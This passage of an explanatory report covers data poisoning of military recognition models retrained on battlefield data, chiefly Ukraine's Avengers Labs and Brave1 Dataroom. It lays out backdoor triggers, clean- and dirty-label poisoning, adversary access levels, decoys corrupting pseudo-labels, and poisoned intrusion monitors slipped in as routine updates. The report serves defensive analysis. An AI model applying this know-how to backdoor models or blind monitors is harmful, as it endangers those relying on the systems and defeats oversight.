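# Data Poisoning When Military AI Models Are Retrained on Operational Data

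## How fielded military models are retrained and how the data can be poisoned

Armed forces use machine learning models to pick out vehicles in drone footage, classify underwater contacts, and flag odd behaviour in computer networks and machinery. A model consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters, which a training program adjusts until the model's outputs match a set of examples, such as photographs that people have labelled "tank" or "truck". After the model enters service, conditions change and its accuracy falls. Its developers then retrain it on newer data, either by starting from scratch or by training the existing model further. Much of the newer data can come from the systems in use. These images, signals, logs and reports are called operational data, as opposed to data made or bought for training.

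In a war, much of what fielded systems record is the enemy, and the enemy has some control over how it looks. In data poisoning, an adversary deliberately alters, adds or removes training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Air Force, describes an "inherent trade-off" in near real-time updates, which keep a model current but also give an adversary more chances to steer it.

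### Drift

Drift is any change in conditions after training that makes a model less accurate, whether or not an adversary contributes to it. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) distinguishes two forms. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answers stay the same. For example, a tank covered in snow is still a tank. In concept drift, the right answer changes, as when an army starts mounting rocket launchers on a type of pickup truck that had always been civilian. Software can often detect covariate shift without labels, but adapting to concept drift usually takes new labelled examples, which are expensive.

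The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, relays a report that in 2024 the algorithms of Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time in good weather and 30% of the time in snow. These figures are second-hand and two years old. The National Academies also list slower causes of lost accuracy: changes in the landscapes shown in satellite images, dirt on sensors, and updates to sensor software.

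Adversaries also cause drift. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, reports that target-recognition models need continuous real-world data because adversaries keep refining their evasion tactics. According to the trade outlet Verdict, the US Navy turned in 2022 to the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, over concerns that its models for underwater use were inaccurate and slow to adapt to enemy attacks or changing environments.

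*Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025) found that models which classify traffic on civilian networks lose significant precision within a week or two. A tank recogniser may not go stale that quickly. The same study warns against constant retraining in response to drift, because extra rounds when the data have not really changed can fit the model to unstable features for a tiny gain. Teams often retrain on a fixed schedule or when some measure of drift crosses a threshold. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026), also a civilian study, describes both rules as brittle, since a setting that suits one period triggers retraining too often or too rarely in another. An adversary who learns the schedule could time staged activity to match it, or could abruptly change how things look to push drift past the threshold.

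### From sensor to new model

The retraining loop has seven steps: sensing, recording, selection for upload, labelling, training, testing and release.

A reconnaissance drone, for example, films whatever is in view, including anything the enemy has put there. It may also record the time, its position and the current model's detections. A fleet can easily produce more video than its links can carry or its analysts can watch, so an operator or a rule selects a fraction for upload.

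One sensible rule for choosing retraining data is to keep the inputs that the current model handles badly. *Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization* (2025) tested this on civilian models that analyse computer code, using a tool named Prom to identify inputs that had drifted from the training data. For models that detect software vulnerabilities, relabelling up to 5% of those inputs and updating the models raised average accuracy on code from a later period from 13.5% to 72.5%. A small, well-chosen set of new examples can therefore change a model's behaviour substantially. An adversary could exploit this selection rule, because an object staged to look unfamiliar is more likely to be selected for upload.

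Labelling attaches to each example the answer the model will be trained to give. Either a person or the current model can supply that answer, and one supplied by the model is called a pseudo-label. Pseudo-labels take almost no human effort, but they can carry the current model's mistakes into the retrained one.

Developers can retrain a model on the whole archive or only the latest batch, and they can pool data from many sensors. *ECCO* (2025), a civilian study, pooled data from video cameras whose surroundings changed in similar ways at similar times. The shared model was more accurate than separately retrained models using the same computing power, and about as accurate with a third of it. A force with hundreds of identical drones would find that attractive. But data from one camera can then affect the model on every camera that shares it.

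Testing ought to catch a bad model before release. The US Department of Defense set out its procedures in DoD Manual 5000.101 (2024), under which testers keep back an independent test dataset that has no example in common with the training data and that developers never receive. The manual also calls for that dataset to grow over time so that it reflects real operations. If the additions come from the same field recordings as the training data, staged material can get into the test as well. (The manual's definition of data poisoning does cover data for validation and testing.)

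Release sends the new parameters to the fielded systems. The loop then starts again, with a new model producing the detections and the pseudo-labels.

### Poisoning and evasion

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2, provides the standard vocabulary for attacks on this loop. It separates attacks by when they happen. Poisoning happens during training, while evasion happens afterwards, when an attacker fools the finished model with a misleading input but does not change the model.

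On a battlefield, one act can be both evasion and poisoning. Soldiers drape a net over a vehicle and the drone's model misses it, which is evasion. The drone records the scene, an analyst also misses the vehicle and marks the frame "empty", and the frame goes into the next training set. With enough such frames, the next model learns to treat a vehicle under that kind of net as background. The soldiers have poisoned the data if they counted on this happening. If they only wanted to hide, the effect is the same but accidental, and DoD's manual extends the term to include such accidents by referring to "inadvertent or malicious data poisoning".

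Vassilev and colleagues also divide poisoning by the attacker's goal. One type, availability poisoning, degrades the model's overall performance until it is unusable. In an early civilian example, researchers trained spam filters on "spam" full of words from legitimate mail, and the filters then flagged more legitimate mail. Such broad degradation usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures. An attacker who only flips labels may also need to corrupt a large share of the data.

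Targeted poisoning changes a model's output only for a few chosen inputs or one subgroup, so overall accuracy may barely change. For example, a poisoned model might misclassify one type of air-defence launcher but still identify every other vehicle correctly. Vassilev and colleagues describe such attacks as "notoriously challenging to defend against" and cite an impossibility result for subgroup poisoning.

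A backdoor is behaviour planted in training that appears only when a chosen pattern, object or signal, called the trigger, is present. Researchers demonstrated the first one in 2017 by adding a small patch to some training images and changing their labels to a class of their choice. The trained model then assigned images with the patch to that class. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) describes a hypothetical classifier, trained on a doctored copy of the civilian photograph collection ImageNet, that labels military planes as airliners whenever a small magenta patch is present. Backdoors like this are difficult to find in testing because the model behaves normally without the trigger, and the National Academies consider it intractable to test against every possible trigger.

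Backdoors are the only attacks in the NIST taxonomy that require control of both the training data and the later input, so someone has to get the trigger in front of the model at the right moment. Many published attacks assume that the attacker can edit the image digitally. *AutoDetect* (2025), a study of military object detection from the Dutch research organisation TNO, judges this improbable against military systems because strict cybersecurity protects them. An attacker who uses a physical trigger, such as a painted panel on a vehicle, does not need to break into the system to edit the image.

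Dirty-label poisoning relies on false labels. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker corrupts only the examples, and every label still looks correct. Vassilev and colleagues consider clean-label poisoning more realistic because an attacker often cannot reach the labels, though it typically takes more poisoned examples to create a backdoor this way. Deception has features of both. If an analyst mistakes a plywood launcher for a real one, the label is false even though the enemy never altered it.

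Vassilev and colleagues say poisoning is difficult to carry out in the real world because it requires some control over the training process. The incidents they document are all civilian: users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot in less than 24 hours in 2016, attackers aimed mass mailings at Gmail's spam filter, and near-copies of a ransomware family reached the VirusTotal malware service through a sharing platform. In each case, the attackers acted after the model's release and relied on its continual updates. Attackers could exploit a military model in the same way if developers keep retraining it on field data.

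### Three levels of access

What an adversary can do depends on how far into the loop it reaches. The National Academies propose two scenarios for Air Force red teams, which play the attacker in tests. In one, the adversary influences training through camouflage, concealment and denial, without breaking any computer security. In the other, it tries to breach the network first. Three levels of access fit the loop better than two, because a breach can mean a hijacked video link or an intruder in the training archive, and these let the adversary do very different things.

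| Level of access | What the adversary controls | Steps it touches directly | Steps it can influence through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Objects, movements or traffic that a sensor picks up | Sensing | Selection, labelling, training |
| Sensor or link | A sensor, or the connection that carries its data | Sensing, recording, selection for upload | Labelling, training |
| Store | Saved data or labels | Labelling, training; testing, if the test data are within reach | Release |

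An adversary with scene access manipulates what the camera films. The recordings are genuine, so checking for tampered files will not reveal the attack. But the adversary has less precise control, because it cannot choose which frames the other side uploads or how analysts label them.

An adversary that controls a sensor or link can avoid some of that guesswork, because it can insert, replay, alter or drop recordings. It still cannot write the labels, unless a drone uploads its own pseudo-labels with the video over a link the adversary controls.

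Store access is the most precise. An intruder can change labels outright and choose how many examples to corrupt, and one who also reaches the test data can help the resulting model pass. (An intruder who can rewrite the finished parameters has no need of poisoned data at all. NIST treats that separately, as model poisoning.)

The National Academies put cyber access first among the likely routes and say that ordinary software and network threats often outweigh those specific to AI. They also found that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems with their usual protections. Both judgements support spending on conventional security, which is reasonable for protecting data links and data stores. But conventional security does little to stop an adversary from altering the scene that sensors record, because doing so requires no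 intrusion into the system.

### Recent data or the whole archive

The poisoning rate, which is the share of training examples that an attacker has altered or supplied, depends heavily on which data developers train on. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an adversary with scene access stages decoys and 2,000 frames of them get through selection. If developers train on the latest update of 50,000 frames, the rate is 2,000 / 50,000, or 4%. If they train on an archive of 5 million frames that includes the update, the same decoys produce a rate of 2,000 / 5,000,000, or 0.04%, which is one hundred times lower.

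Many arrangements fall in between. If half the examples in each round of training come from the update and half from older, clean frames, the staged frames make up 2% of the total. An adversary can also offset dilution by poisoning many updates. An archive of 5 million frames is the same size as a hundred such updates, so if the adversary got 2,000 frames into every one of them, staged frames would again make up 4% of the data.

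Diluting the poisoned frames also dilutes the legitimate ones. The other 48,000 frames in the update, which show the new conditions the developers want the model to learn, such as snow, shrink from 96% of the training data to just under 1%. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets, which lets them retrain quickly as the battlefield changes. That speed is a good reason to accept the risk of poisoning, but a batch of staged frames would have a large influence on a model trained on so little data.

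These calculations assume that an attack's success depends on the share of training examples that are poisoned. For backdoors, the number of poisoned examples may matter more, in which case a large archive offers less protection than the percentages suggest.

### A poisoned model as a routine update

The last step of the loop is easy to see in satellites, because operators normally change their software by radio. MITRE's *Poison AI/ML Training Data*, an entry in a public cyber defence knowledge base funded by the US National Security Agency, describes how a tainted model could get aboard. The text comes from the Aerospace Corporation, whose SPARTA catalogue of techniques for attacking spacecraft includes the same description in *Modify On-Board Values* (2022).

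The adversary first tampers with data on the ground, which may be a science archive, simulated scenes, or the "housekeeping" readings that a spacecraft sends back about its own condition. The operator's engineers train a model on that data. The model appears valid, so they package it and uplink it as a routine update. The update comes from the right operator, with the right keys, on the expected day, and checking a cryptographic signature would confirm who sent the file but would not reveal that the training data had been altered. Later, a simple pattern in imagery, telemetry or radio signals makes the model misclassify something, suppress a detection or raise a false alarm at a time and place the adversary chooses.

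SPARTA's *On-Board Values Obfuscation* (2022) applies the same idea to the monitors meant to detect intrusions. The poisoned detector learns to treat the attacker's behaviour as normal, and it too arrives as a routine update. SPARTA gives this version a higher risk score than the previous one, but the scores are notional and neither entry reports an actual incident.

For recovery, SPARTA lists removing the affected data, retraining from a trusted dataset, and rolling back to a validated earlier model. It gives priority to preventing unauthorised changes and catching suspicious inputs before training, because these repairs may leave some affected behaviours undetected. Rolling back is the quickest of the three, but it can restore the model whose falling accuracy prompted retraining.

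## Ukraine's route from front-line footage to new models

Ukraine's military has the best-documented retraining loop of any army at war. Its drones film the front, a state archive keeps labelled frames from the footage, companies train target-recognition models on those frames, and some of the models go into use at the front. Official statements and press reports about the archive mention no Russian attempt to poison it, but they give enough detail to work out where an attempt could start.

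### DELTA and Avengers Labs

The loop begins in DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield management and situational awareness system (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). Its video module, VEZHA, streams drone footage. According to an older report from the Ukrainian technology site ITC.ua, a recognition model named Avengers in VEZHA picks out enemy equipment that a tired operator might miss. The report says the defence ministry's innovation centre trains the model on new material. DELTA therefore supplies the footage and runs models trained on it.

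Avengers began as an internal tool. Hunder reported for Reuters that it collected video from drones and security cameras. The ministry had said that Avengers spotted 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. In November 2024, CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* still described the country's military AI as experimental and mostly confined to supporting roles.

In March 2026 the Cabinet of Ministers adopted a resolution that lets Ukrainian companies and foreign partners train their own models on the data, as the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine announced in *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*. They do this through Avengers Labs, a platform that British officials call Avengers AI Labs. In August the ministry reported in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that the platform had 5 million annotated frames, which are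 stills labelled with what they show. Most come directly from DELTA, and the ministry continuously adds more that have "practical value in combat conditions". The frames show tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets, including the Shahed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities.

Five million annotated frames is a small amount of video, equal to about 46 hours of continuous filming at 30 frames a second. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that Ukraine has opened more than two million hours of combat drone footage to allies and adds over five terabytes a day. It is unclear whether the Avengers frames come from that footage. If they do, only about one frame in 43,000 has been annotated, and the people or software selecting frames have a great deal of influence over what the models learn.

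The ministry also says that a detector trained on the Avengers frames processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70% of all enemy targets in real time. DroneXL (2026) presents the 100,000 feeds as the archive's intake, but the ministry gives the number as the detector's workload and does not say how much of that video becomes training data. Calculating a share of all targets requires knowing how many the detector missed. If analysts counted those by watching the same video, they would have left out any vehicle hidden well enough to fool both them and the detector, and the true share would be lower than 70%. The ministry does not explain its method in the announcement. It also gives no false-alarm rate, which a reader would need to judge how well the detector copes with decoys.

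Mistakes matter more as the models control more of the mission. The ministry describes two common uses. In one, an operator picks a target and the drone corrects its own course in the last stage of flight. In the other, the drone enters a designated area, finds a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". An operator can overrule a bad detection in the first case, at least before the drone takes over, but the ministry does not say in its announcement whether anyone can in the second.

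### The Brave1 Dataroom

A separate platform serves the companies that build interceptor drones. In January 2026 Brave1, Ukraine's government-backed defence technology cluster, opened the Dataroom, which runs on software from the American company Palantir. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, the first datasets held visual and thermal images of aerial targets, including Shaheds, drawn from material service members had collected. Developers must pass a security check to get access. At launch the Dataroom admitted only Ukrainian industry, mainly because the data were so sensitive, according to Gosselin-Malo's *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (2026).

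By June more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. The datasets by then covered different weather, times of day and types of sensor. That variety helps against drift and makes it harder for a model to rely on quirks of a single camera or season.

Press reports sometimes treat the two platforms as one. UNITED24 Media's *500,000 Hours of Ukraine Combat Footage Are Now Training the Next Generation*, for instance, credits the Dataroom with the millions of annotated frames that the ministry attributes to Avengers Labs. The distinction matters for poisoning because a corrupted file in one archive may not exist in the other. But both archives depend on recordings of the same enemy from Ukrainian sensors. Gosselin-Malo cites an estimate by Ukraine's commander, Oleksandr Syrskyi,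 that Russia can build more than 400 Shahed-type drones a day. Russia decides what those drones look like, so if it changed their paint or shape at the factory, the change would soon appear in both archives.

### Who may train on the data

More than 30 Ukrainian companies were using Avengers Labs by late September 2026, and three of the resulting products were in use on the battlefield, according to the ministry, as reported in RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine’s Avengers Labs platform* (2026).

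Foreign governments want access because the data is, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026), crucial for teaching models the patterns, shapes and behaviour of people and machines in combat, and because few other countries have any. Germany came first, when Ukraine announced in April 2026 that German partners would get battlefield information from DELTA and other military systems to train and improve AI models, as Antoniuk reports.

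Britain followed on August 24, when President Volodymyr Zelensky and Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed an AI partnership in Kyiv. Officials call Britain the first foreign partner to enter Avengers Labs, despite the earlier German deal. According to Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, this is because Ukraine had shared combat data with allies for AI training before but had not let a foreign country use the machine-learning platform itself.

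The British companies had not yet started work on the platform when the two governments announced the programme on September 25. The British defence ministry was inviting proposals for models that keep drones working when communications or satellite navigation fail, and planned to choose up to 12 firms. *Велика Британія першою серед партнерів долучається до Avengers Labs* (2026), an article in the Ukrainian computing magazine Компьютерное Обозрение, reported on September 30 that the selection would finish within weeks and that the winners would then have to clear Ukrainian export controls.

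Some joint projects had started earlier. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* describes a pilot that uses Ukrainian data and British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor for guarding military bases. The government suggests airports, prisons, railways and energy plants as later sites. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said Britain was considering the Avengers data for "decision support and target identification functions".

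Companies can also get Ukrainian footage without going through the ministry's platforms. *Half a Million Hours of Ukraine Drone Footage Added to AI Dataset* (Zavadska, 2026) reports that the American company Enabled Intelligence launched a dataset with more than 500,000 hours of drone video from the war in June 2026. Approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO-allied countries can obtain it. According to DefenseScoop's *Data from half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage* (2026), the company's chief executive expects the dataset to appeal to customers who want to train models faster, because it reduces the need for labelling and validation. However, a customer who skips validation relies entirely on the seller to catch any problems in the footage.

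### Where Russia could interfere

The table follows the seven steps of the retraining loop. The middle column comes from the ministry's statements and the reports on them. The right-hand column is inferred from how such loops work, and no source reports that Russia has done anything it describes.

| Step | What the published accounts say | What Russia could do (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Thousands of cameras and infrared sensors film Russian troops and equipment | Change how its forces look or behave on camera |
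| Recording | Most frames come from DELTA | Send false video through a captured drone or a hijacked link |
| Selection | The ministry adds data with practical combat value | Stage scenes that look new or important |
| Labelling | The frames carry annotations | Mislead the annotators, or change labels after a break-in |
| Training | Companies train their models inside the platform | Benefit from any fault already in the data |
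| Testing | Companies also test models inside the platform | Benefit if staged frames are in the test data too |
| Release | Three products work at the front | Watch which targets the drones miss, then adapt |

Sensing is the easiest step for Russia to affect. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* describes videos of soldiers jumping and drivers swerving to avoid drones. These drivers swerve to survive, but the videos would also record manoeuvres that Russian commanders ordered to influence the next model. Decoys, which both armies use, enter the record in the same way.

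Releasing a new model gives Russia feedback, because its troops can see which vehicles Ukrainian drones attack and which they pass over. They cannot tell from one missed vehicle whether the model, the pilot or the weather was responsible, but a pattern could emerge over hundreds of flights. An attacker who lacked this feedback would have to stage scenes for months without knowing whether any had reached the archive.

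Labelling is the hardest step to assess, because the ministry described the frames as annotated in its March and August announcements but did not say who annotates them. People may do all the labelling, or they may correct labels proposed by the existing detector, which is a common way to save work. Livingstone reports that the platform also holds sensor data covering millions of object detections. If a model made those detections and developers train on them, they are pseudo-labels.

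Suppose 1,000 Russian vehicles pass in front of Ukrainian cameras and the detector finds 700, in line with the ministry's figure. If annotators label only what the detector has flagged, the archive gains 700 correct examples and nothing about the other 300 vehicles. If the frames with the missed vehicles are also added, marked as empty ground, the archive gains up to 300 false examples. Retraining on those would make the detector more likely to miss similar vehicles. Russia would only need to find a form of cover that works and keep using it. Annotators who search every frame without relying on the detector would prevent this, except where the cover fools them too.

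Russia could do more if it gained access to DELTA, through either a drone's video link or the stored labels. Ukraine has good reason to guard both closely, because DELTA also carries information that would help Russia much sooner than a poisoned model would.

### One archive behind many models

According to the ministry's August announcement, it is "virtually impossible" for a private company to build a dataset of this scale and quality. This is the main argument for a shared archive, and a good one. But a bad batch of frames could affect every model trained on it, including the ministry's own detector, the models of more than 30 Ukrainian companies and, once they start work, those of the British firms. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent*, signed by Zelensky and Burnham, also envisages sharing the partnership's results with other trusted allies, so a faulty model could reach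 an army that has never seen the original footage.

Companies will choose different types of network and training methods, which gives some protection against faults in the methods but much less against faults in the data. Frames that show a launcher under netting but are labeled "empty" will tend to mislead every competently trained model that uses them.

Shared faults weaken a standard safeguard, which is checking one model's results against another's. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of launchers, again with invented numbers. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same launcher in 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of cases, or 10 launchers out of 1,000. If the same bad frames cause all the mistakes, both detectors miss the same 100 launchers out of 1,000. A commander who sees two such models agree would be far too confident, particularly if they come from different companies in different countries.

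There are three reasons to think the danger is smaller than this suggests. The first is dilution, since a few thousand staged frames are a tiny share of so large an archive, though this protects a company less if it trains mainly on the kind of frame that was staged. For example, a company that builds a detector for air defence launchers may train mostly on frames that show launchers. If the archive had 20,000 of those and 2,000 were staged, 10% of the launcher frames would be poisoned.

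A shared archive is also easier to repair. Once the ministry discovers a bad batch, it can delete it in one place, and no company will train on it again. Models already in service keep the fault until their makers retrain them, so the ministry would need a record of which models were trained on the batch.

The third reason is that many users might notice a problem sooner than a single user would. This can work well with an open dataset, because people look at the pictures, argue about odd labels and report mistakes. Avengers Labs gives its users much less opportunity to do this.

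### What the locked platform prevents

Companies train and test their models inside a protected perimeter. They get no direct access to the contents of the dataset and cannot download it, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's account of the ministry's September statement. The government planned this from the start: in March the prime minister, Yuliia Svyrydenko, said manufacturers would train models without direct access to sensitive databases, as Interfax-Ukraine reported. (DW writes of "direct access" for allies, which conflicts with this. The ministry runs the platform and its account is more likely to be right.)

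According to published accounts, companies cannot download or transfer the frames, which makes the archive harder to steal. A stolen copy would show Russia which of its vehicles Ukraine has filmed well and which it has hardly filmed. Russian engineers could also train a similar detector on the copy and test camouflage against it, which would help with both evasion and poisoning. The accounts do not mention whether companies can alter the frames. A sensible design would forbid that too, so that a dishonest employee at one company could not corrupt the data for all the others.

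The perimeter does nothing to stop staged footage. If a Ukrainian drone films a decoy, the footage reaches the archive through DELTA, the approved route, and the perimeter then protects it like any other footage. The footage stays inside the perimeter, but models trained on it have to leave to be used on drones, and they retain whatever they learned from bad frames.

Preventing companies from seeing the training images may even make staged footage harder to find. A company whose model behaves strangely around one type of vehicle would normally inspect those images. Without access, it can only report the behaviour and ask the ministry to investigate. The ministry could reduce this problem by letting a few vetted outside specialists examine samples within the perimeter, without any footage leaving it.

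Ukraine also anonymises the data and delays their release to protect troops who are still fighting, Livingstone reports. Somebody could use the delay to examine the footage for poisoning, but troop safety is the only purpose given in the reports. Anonymising may remove the unit, place and time of a recording, which an investigator would want if a batch looked suspicious. This does little harm if the ministry keeps the originals with those details.

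### Published checks on incoming footage

The ministry has published in some detail its checks on which companies may use the data. An applicant to Avengers Labs must have no owners or managers with ties to Russia, own no business there, be under no sanctions, and neither operate nor have premises in occupied territory. The Dataroom has its own security procedure for deciding who may use the data.

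The ministry's announcements about the two platforms describe no comparable check on the footage itself. The closest is the statement that new data must have practical value in combat. That implies some selection for usefulness, but a well-made decoy in a realistic position would probably pass. The British-Ukrainian declaration promises "joint assurance", "secure data and compute pathways" and academic research on AI assurance. "Joint assurance" usually covers evidence that a system works safely and as intended. The declaration gives no details of these measures and creates no legal obligations.

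Ukraine may be checking its data without publishing how. Its analysts have spent years sorting real Russian equipment from fake, and the annotators may well use what those analysts know. The ministry also has good reason to keep quiet, since Russia could use a published list of checks to design staged scenes that pass them. When Hunder asked about Avengers, the ministry declined to provide information. An ally could reasonably ask for a confidential briefing on the checks before deploying a model trained on the platform.

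### Russia's platform

Russia says it has built something similar. Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (October 12, 2026) relayed a defence ministry statement about a service that gives developers of unmanned systems recorded drone combat data for training military neural networks. More than 40 organisations had joined, according to the report. The repository holds processed video from first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an on-board camera, and from other multirotor and fixed-wing aircraft. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and these are the ministry's own claims, but Russia is very likely collecting such footage. Hunder had already reported that Russia was promoting target recognition in its Lancet strike drones.

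The Russian ministry says cryptography and authentication protect the platform. These control who can open the repository, but it remains exposed to staged scenes, as Ukraine's is. Russian drones film Ukrainian vehicles, so Ukrainian troops can influence the footage Russia's developers train on, just as Russian troops can influence the frames in Avengers Labs.

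## Decoys and staged scenes that become training data

Armies use decoys to draw fire or waste the enemy's time, and a decoy succeeds if it fools whoever sees it at the time. If the enemy also records the scene and trains on the recording, the decoy can affect later models too. The army that built the decoy has only scene access, so a person or model on the enemy's side assigns the label. The harm from the recording depends largely on where that label comes from.

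### Decoys in Kosovo and Ukraine

During NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, crude decoys worked well against trained human pilots and analysts. The Independent reported that Serbian forces built fake tanks from black logs on old lorry wheels, and that these took many more hits than the real ones. Serbian forces also protected a bridge by building a fake one out of polyethylene sheeting 300 metres away, which NATO "destroyed" many times.

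The number of real vehicles NATO hit is still disputed. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks*, the Pentagon gave a tentative estimate in June 1999, and NATO published a lower count that September. In May 2000, Newsweek reported far lower figures from an unpublished Air Force document. Democracy Now!'s *Serbian Historian Responds to Pentagon Report* presents those figures alongside the Pentagon's.

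| Count | Tanks | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon estimate, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO count, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Air Force document, reported May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* rejects the charge of a cover-up and says Newsweek had a working draft from one part of the investigation. The lowest count covers targets that investigators could verify as destroyed, while NATO's covers successful strikes. Some of the gap must come from wrecks that Serbian forces removed and from bombs that hit nothing, so decoys can't explain all of it.

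Since 2024, Russia has sent unarmed decoy drones, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, against Ukraine alongside armed Shaheds, according to *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026). Both decoys carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar strongly enough to make a small drone look like a Shahed. Maurin relays press reports that decoys made up half of the swarms, and links to a Ukrainian report that puts the share at about 40%. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Ukraine uses its own long-range decoy, the Spectr, to exhaust Russian air defences.

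Some deception changes how a real object looks. In 2023 Russia laid car tyres over the wings of bombers parked at its Engels air base, reportedly to confuse missiles that match sensor images against stored ones.

A staged scene need not contain any object at all. In January 2025 Maurin, working in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk, made a fake radio call from a trench that Ukrainian troops were due to occupy. Two minutes later a drone's thermal camera showed two Russian soldiers and an apparent prisoner coming out of a bunker to check. If Russia trained a model on its intercepted calls, the log of that evening would place a Ukrainian soldier where there was none. (Maurin has since founded a company that develops decoys, and so has a commercial interest in showing that they work.)

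### Labels from annotators

If annotators label a decoy "launcher", the next model is more likely to report similar decoys as launchers. It may also mistake cruder decoys for launchers, because the training data has widened what counts as one. For example, a model trained on enough pictures of Serbian decoy tanks made from logs on lorry wheels, all labelled "tank", might start reporting timber trailers as tanks.

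Annotators can prevent this without catching every decoy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they label 1,000 frames of the same type of decoy, marking 700 as "decoy" and 300 as "launcher". A model that picks the likelier label will usually classify this type as a decoy, despite the 300 false labels. If the numbers are reversed, it will usually classify it as a launcher. A decoy therefore has to fool annotators more than half the time, which is much harder than fooling them occasionally.

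Mistakes that follow a pattern are an exception. Annotators might recognise the decoy in every close-up but label it a launcher in every distant shot. The model can learn that pattern and will then classify the decoy as a launcher whenever it is far away, which is probably when the drone's operator most needs help.

The tyres on the bombers would have the opposite effect. A person can see the aircraft despite the tyres and will label the photograph "bomber". Training on it then teaches the model to recognise a disguise that might have fooled the previous version. Human labels are most useful against tricks like this, which can fool a model but not a person.

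Annotators can do better still if they know what happened after the frame was taken. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, says operators can, at least in principle, verify a model's identification of a vehicle and retrain the model if it was wrong. This is the usual argument for trusting such models, but a good decoy undermines it because operators may be checking the identification by looking at the same decoy from the same distance.

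### Labels from strikes

A record that a missile destroyed a tank looks like an unusually good label, because people identified and attacked the target and an official process confirmed the result. A force short of labelled data might well reuse such records for training. The accounts of Kosovo and Ukraine described here include no report of a force doing this, so what follows is hypothetical.

The Kosovo air war gives some idea of how kills are confirmed. NATO pilots claimed 181 hits on tanks, according to a critic's letter in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The US Air Force's European command judged 124 of the claims plausible, and another analysis centre put the figure at 110. The critic says investigators could make a case for only 77, and reached 93 by reclassifying 16 strikes from multiple hits to separate kills. According to the magazine's own article, the investigators were conservative,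 and another 60 tanks were probably struck but could not be confirmed.

If NATO had used all 181 claims as labels, its own final count would not have supported 88 of them (49%). The figure in the Air Force draft would have left 167 (92%) unsupported. Some of those labels could still be correct, because a claim may record a second hit on the same real tank or a hit that the tank survived, so these percentages are not error rates. But even 49% is far more than a developer would expect from records marked "confirmed".

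Decoys would also be overrepresented among strike records, and more convincing decoys would make up a larger share of the training data. If one vehicle in ten is a decoy, and each decoy takes five times as many hits as a real vehicle because it sits in the open and never drives away, there would be 50 hits on decoys for every 90 on real vehicles. Decoys would then supply about 36% of the labels.

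Strike footage from Ukraine is probably more reliable than the claims of pilots flying at 15,000 feet. A drone can stay over the target and film what is left, and a burning wooden decoy does not look much like a burning tank with ammunition inside. A developer using strikes as labels could require footage of the aftermath and leave hits without it unlabelled.

### Labels from the current model

With pseudo-labels, no person looks at the decoy. *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* (2025), a civilian study, describes the usual arrangement, in which a "teacher" model labels objects in unlabelled images and a "student" model trains on those labels as if they were correct. Developers try to remove bad labels, often by keeping only those above a confidence threshold. This filters out mistakes the teacher made with low confidence, but a decoy built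 to match the features the teacher relies on may score as high as a real launcher and stay in the training data.

The student then becomes the next teacher, and is likely to be more confident than the last that the decoy is real. If the first teacher rejects the decoy, each generation instead gets better at ignoring it. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the first few encounters. Maurin writes that a new decoy may exploit "a window of first exposure", which closes once the other side trains on confirmed examples of the fake. Pseudo-labels provide no confirmed examples, so a force that relies on them could stay vulnerable indefinitely. Maurin presents the effects of decoys on automated classifiers as a proposal, not an observed result.

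### Carlini's study of unlabelled data

Researchers have tested this kind of attack only in civilian settings. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) comes closest to the case of an enemy who can stage scenes, because its attacker supplies images but has no control over labels. Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a small labelled dataset and a much larger unlabelled one, for which the model generates its own labels, called pseudo-labels, during training.

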